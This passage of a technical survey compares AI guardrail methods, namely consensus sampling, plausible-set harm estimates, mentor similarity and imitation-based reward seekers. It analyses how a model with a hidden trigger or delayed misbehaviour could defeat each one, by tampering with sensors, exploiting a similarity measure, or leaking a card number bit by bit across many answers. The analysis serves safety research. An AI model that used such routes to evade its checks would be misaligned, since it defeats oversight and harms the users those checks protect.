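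*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. When every candidate has failed, one version tosses a coin and either abstains or returns a failed candidate. It chooses from the candidates that came closest to acceptance, picking the one to which the least cautious models give the most probability. This can lose the protection. For example, if one of three models always produces an unsafe answer that the others would never give, consensus sampling run for a single round never returns that answer, but the variant returns it one time in six.

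### A hypothesis that waits

These methods treat a hypothesis that behaves well until a chosen moment quite differently.

| Method | What it needs | What a waiting hypothesis can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker held close to a consensus imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | The true policy on the list, with enough prior weight | Force a question at a moment of its choosing |
| Harm estimate from the plausible set (Bengio and colleagues) | The true theory on the list, with enough prior weight | Block harmless actions by predicting harm |
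| Mentor and similarity (Plaut and colleagues) | A safe mentor, a limited class of policies, and similar situations that call for similar actions | Propose an action the mentor approved in a situation that only looks similar |
| Consensus sampling (Kalai and colleagues) | At least s safe models that overlap | Influence which safe answer comes out, or force abstention if safe models are not a majority |

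The first two still have a demanding requirement on prior weight. For the 700-bit direct hypothesis, limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires an α below about 2^(−707).

Bengio and colleagues describe a hypothesis whose predictions go wrong only later, although it contains no inhabitants who plan this. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record harm. The two agree until somebody tampers with the sensors, and from then on the data favor the second. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the plausible set until the first tampering. If the first theory counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can reject that first attempt, but it has no such protection afterward.

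Under the mentor method, a policy gains nothing just by agreeing with the mentor for a long time, because the agent won't carry out the policy's proposal unless the mentor took the same action in a nearby situation. The weak point is the measure of distance between situations. An attack might depend on a small detail, such as a changed valve setting, that makes a familiar action deadly. Local generalization requires the measure to place this situation far from the familiar ones, and a detector that missed the detail would let the action through.

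Consensus sampling ignores track records, so a model gains nothing by building one up. If one of three models has a hidden trigger, the other two still protect the user when the trigger appears. But this works only if the models don't share the same flaw. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being malign. If these chances are independent, two or more of the three are malign only 2.8% of the time, but if all three inherited the flaw from the same training method, it is 10%. Drawing the models from a universal mixture would be worse still. In the earlier example, the simulator has 2^200 times the weight of the direct hypothesis, so practically every draw would be the simulator. Models that different groups train in different ways are more likely to fail independently, but their outputs are also likely to overlap less, so consensus sampling would abstain more often.

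An attack can still succeed if a model spreads it over many answers. Kalai and colleagues show that the unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, about 2.3 bits when R is 4. A 20-digit card number contains about 67 bits, so all of it could leak over 29 answers under this bound. Their guarantee covers one prompt at a time and does not cover harm that arises only from a series of interactions.

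Plaut and colleagues likewise score the agent against the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so they don't count the harm an action does by leading to worse situations later. They leave open whether an agent with only one attempt, in a world where some actions are irreversible, can perform nearly as well as possible while asking for help less and less often.
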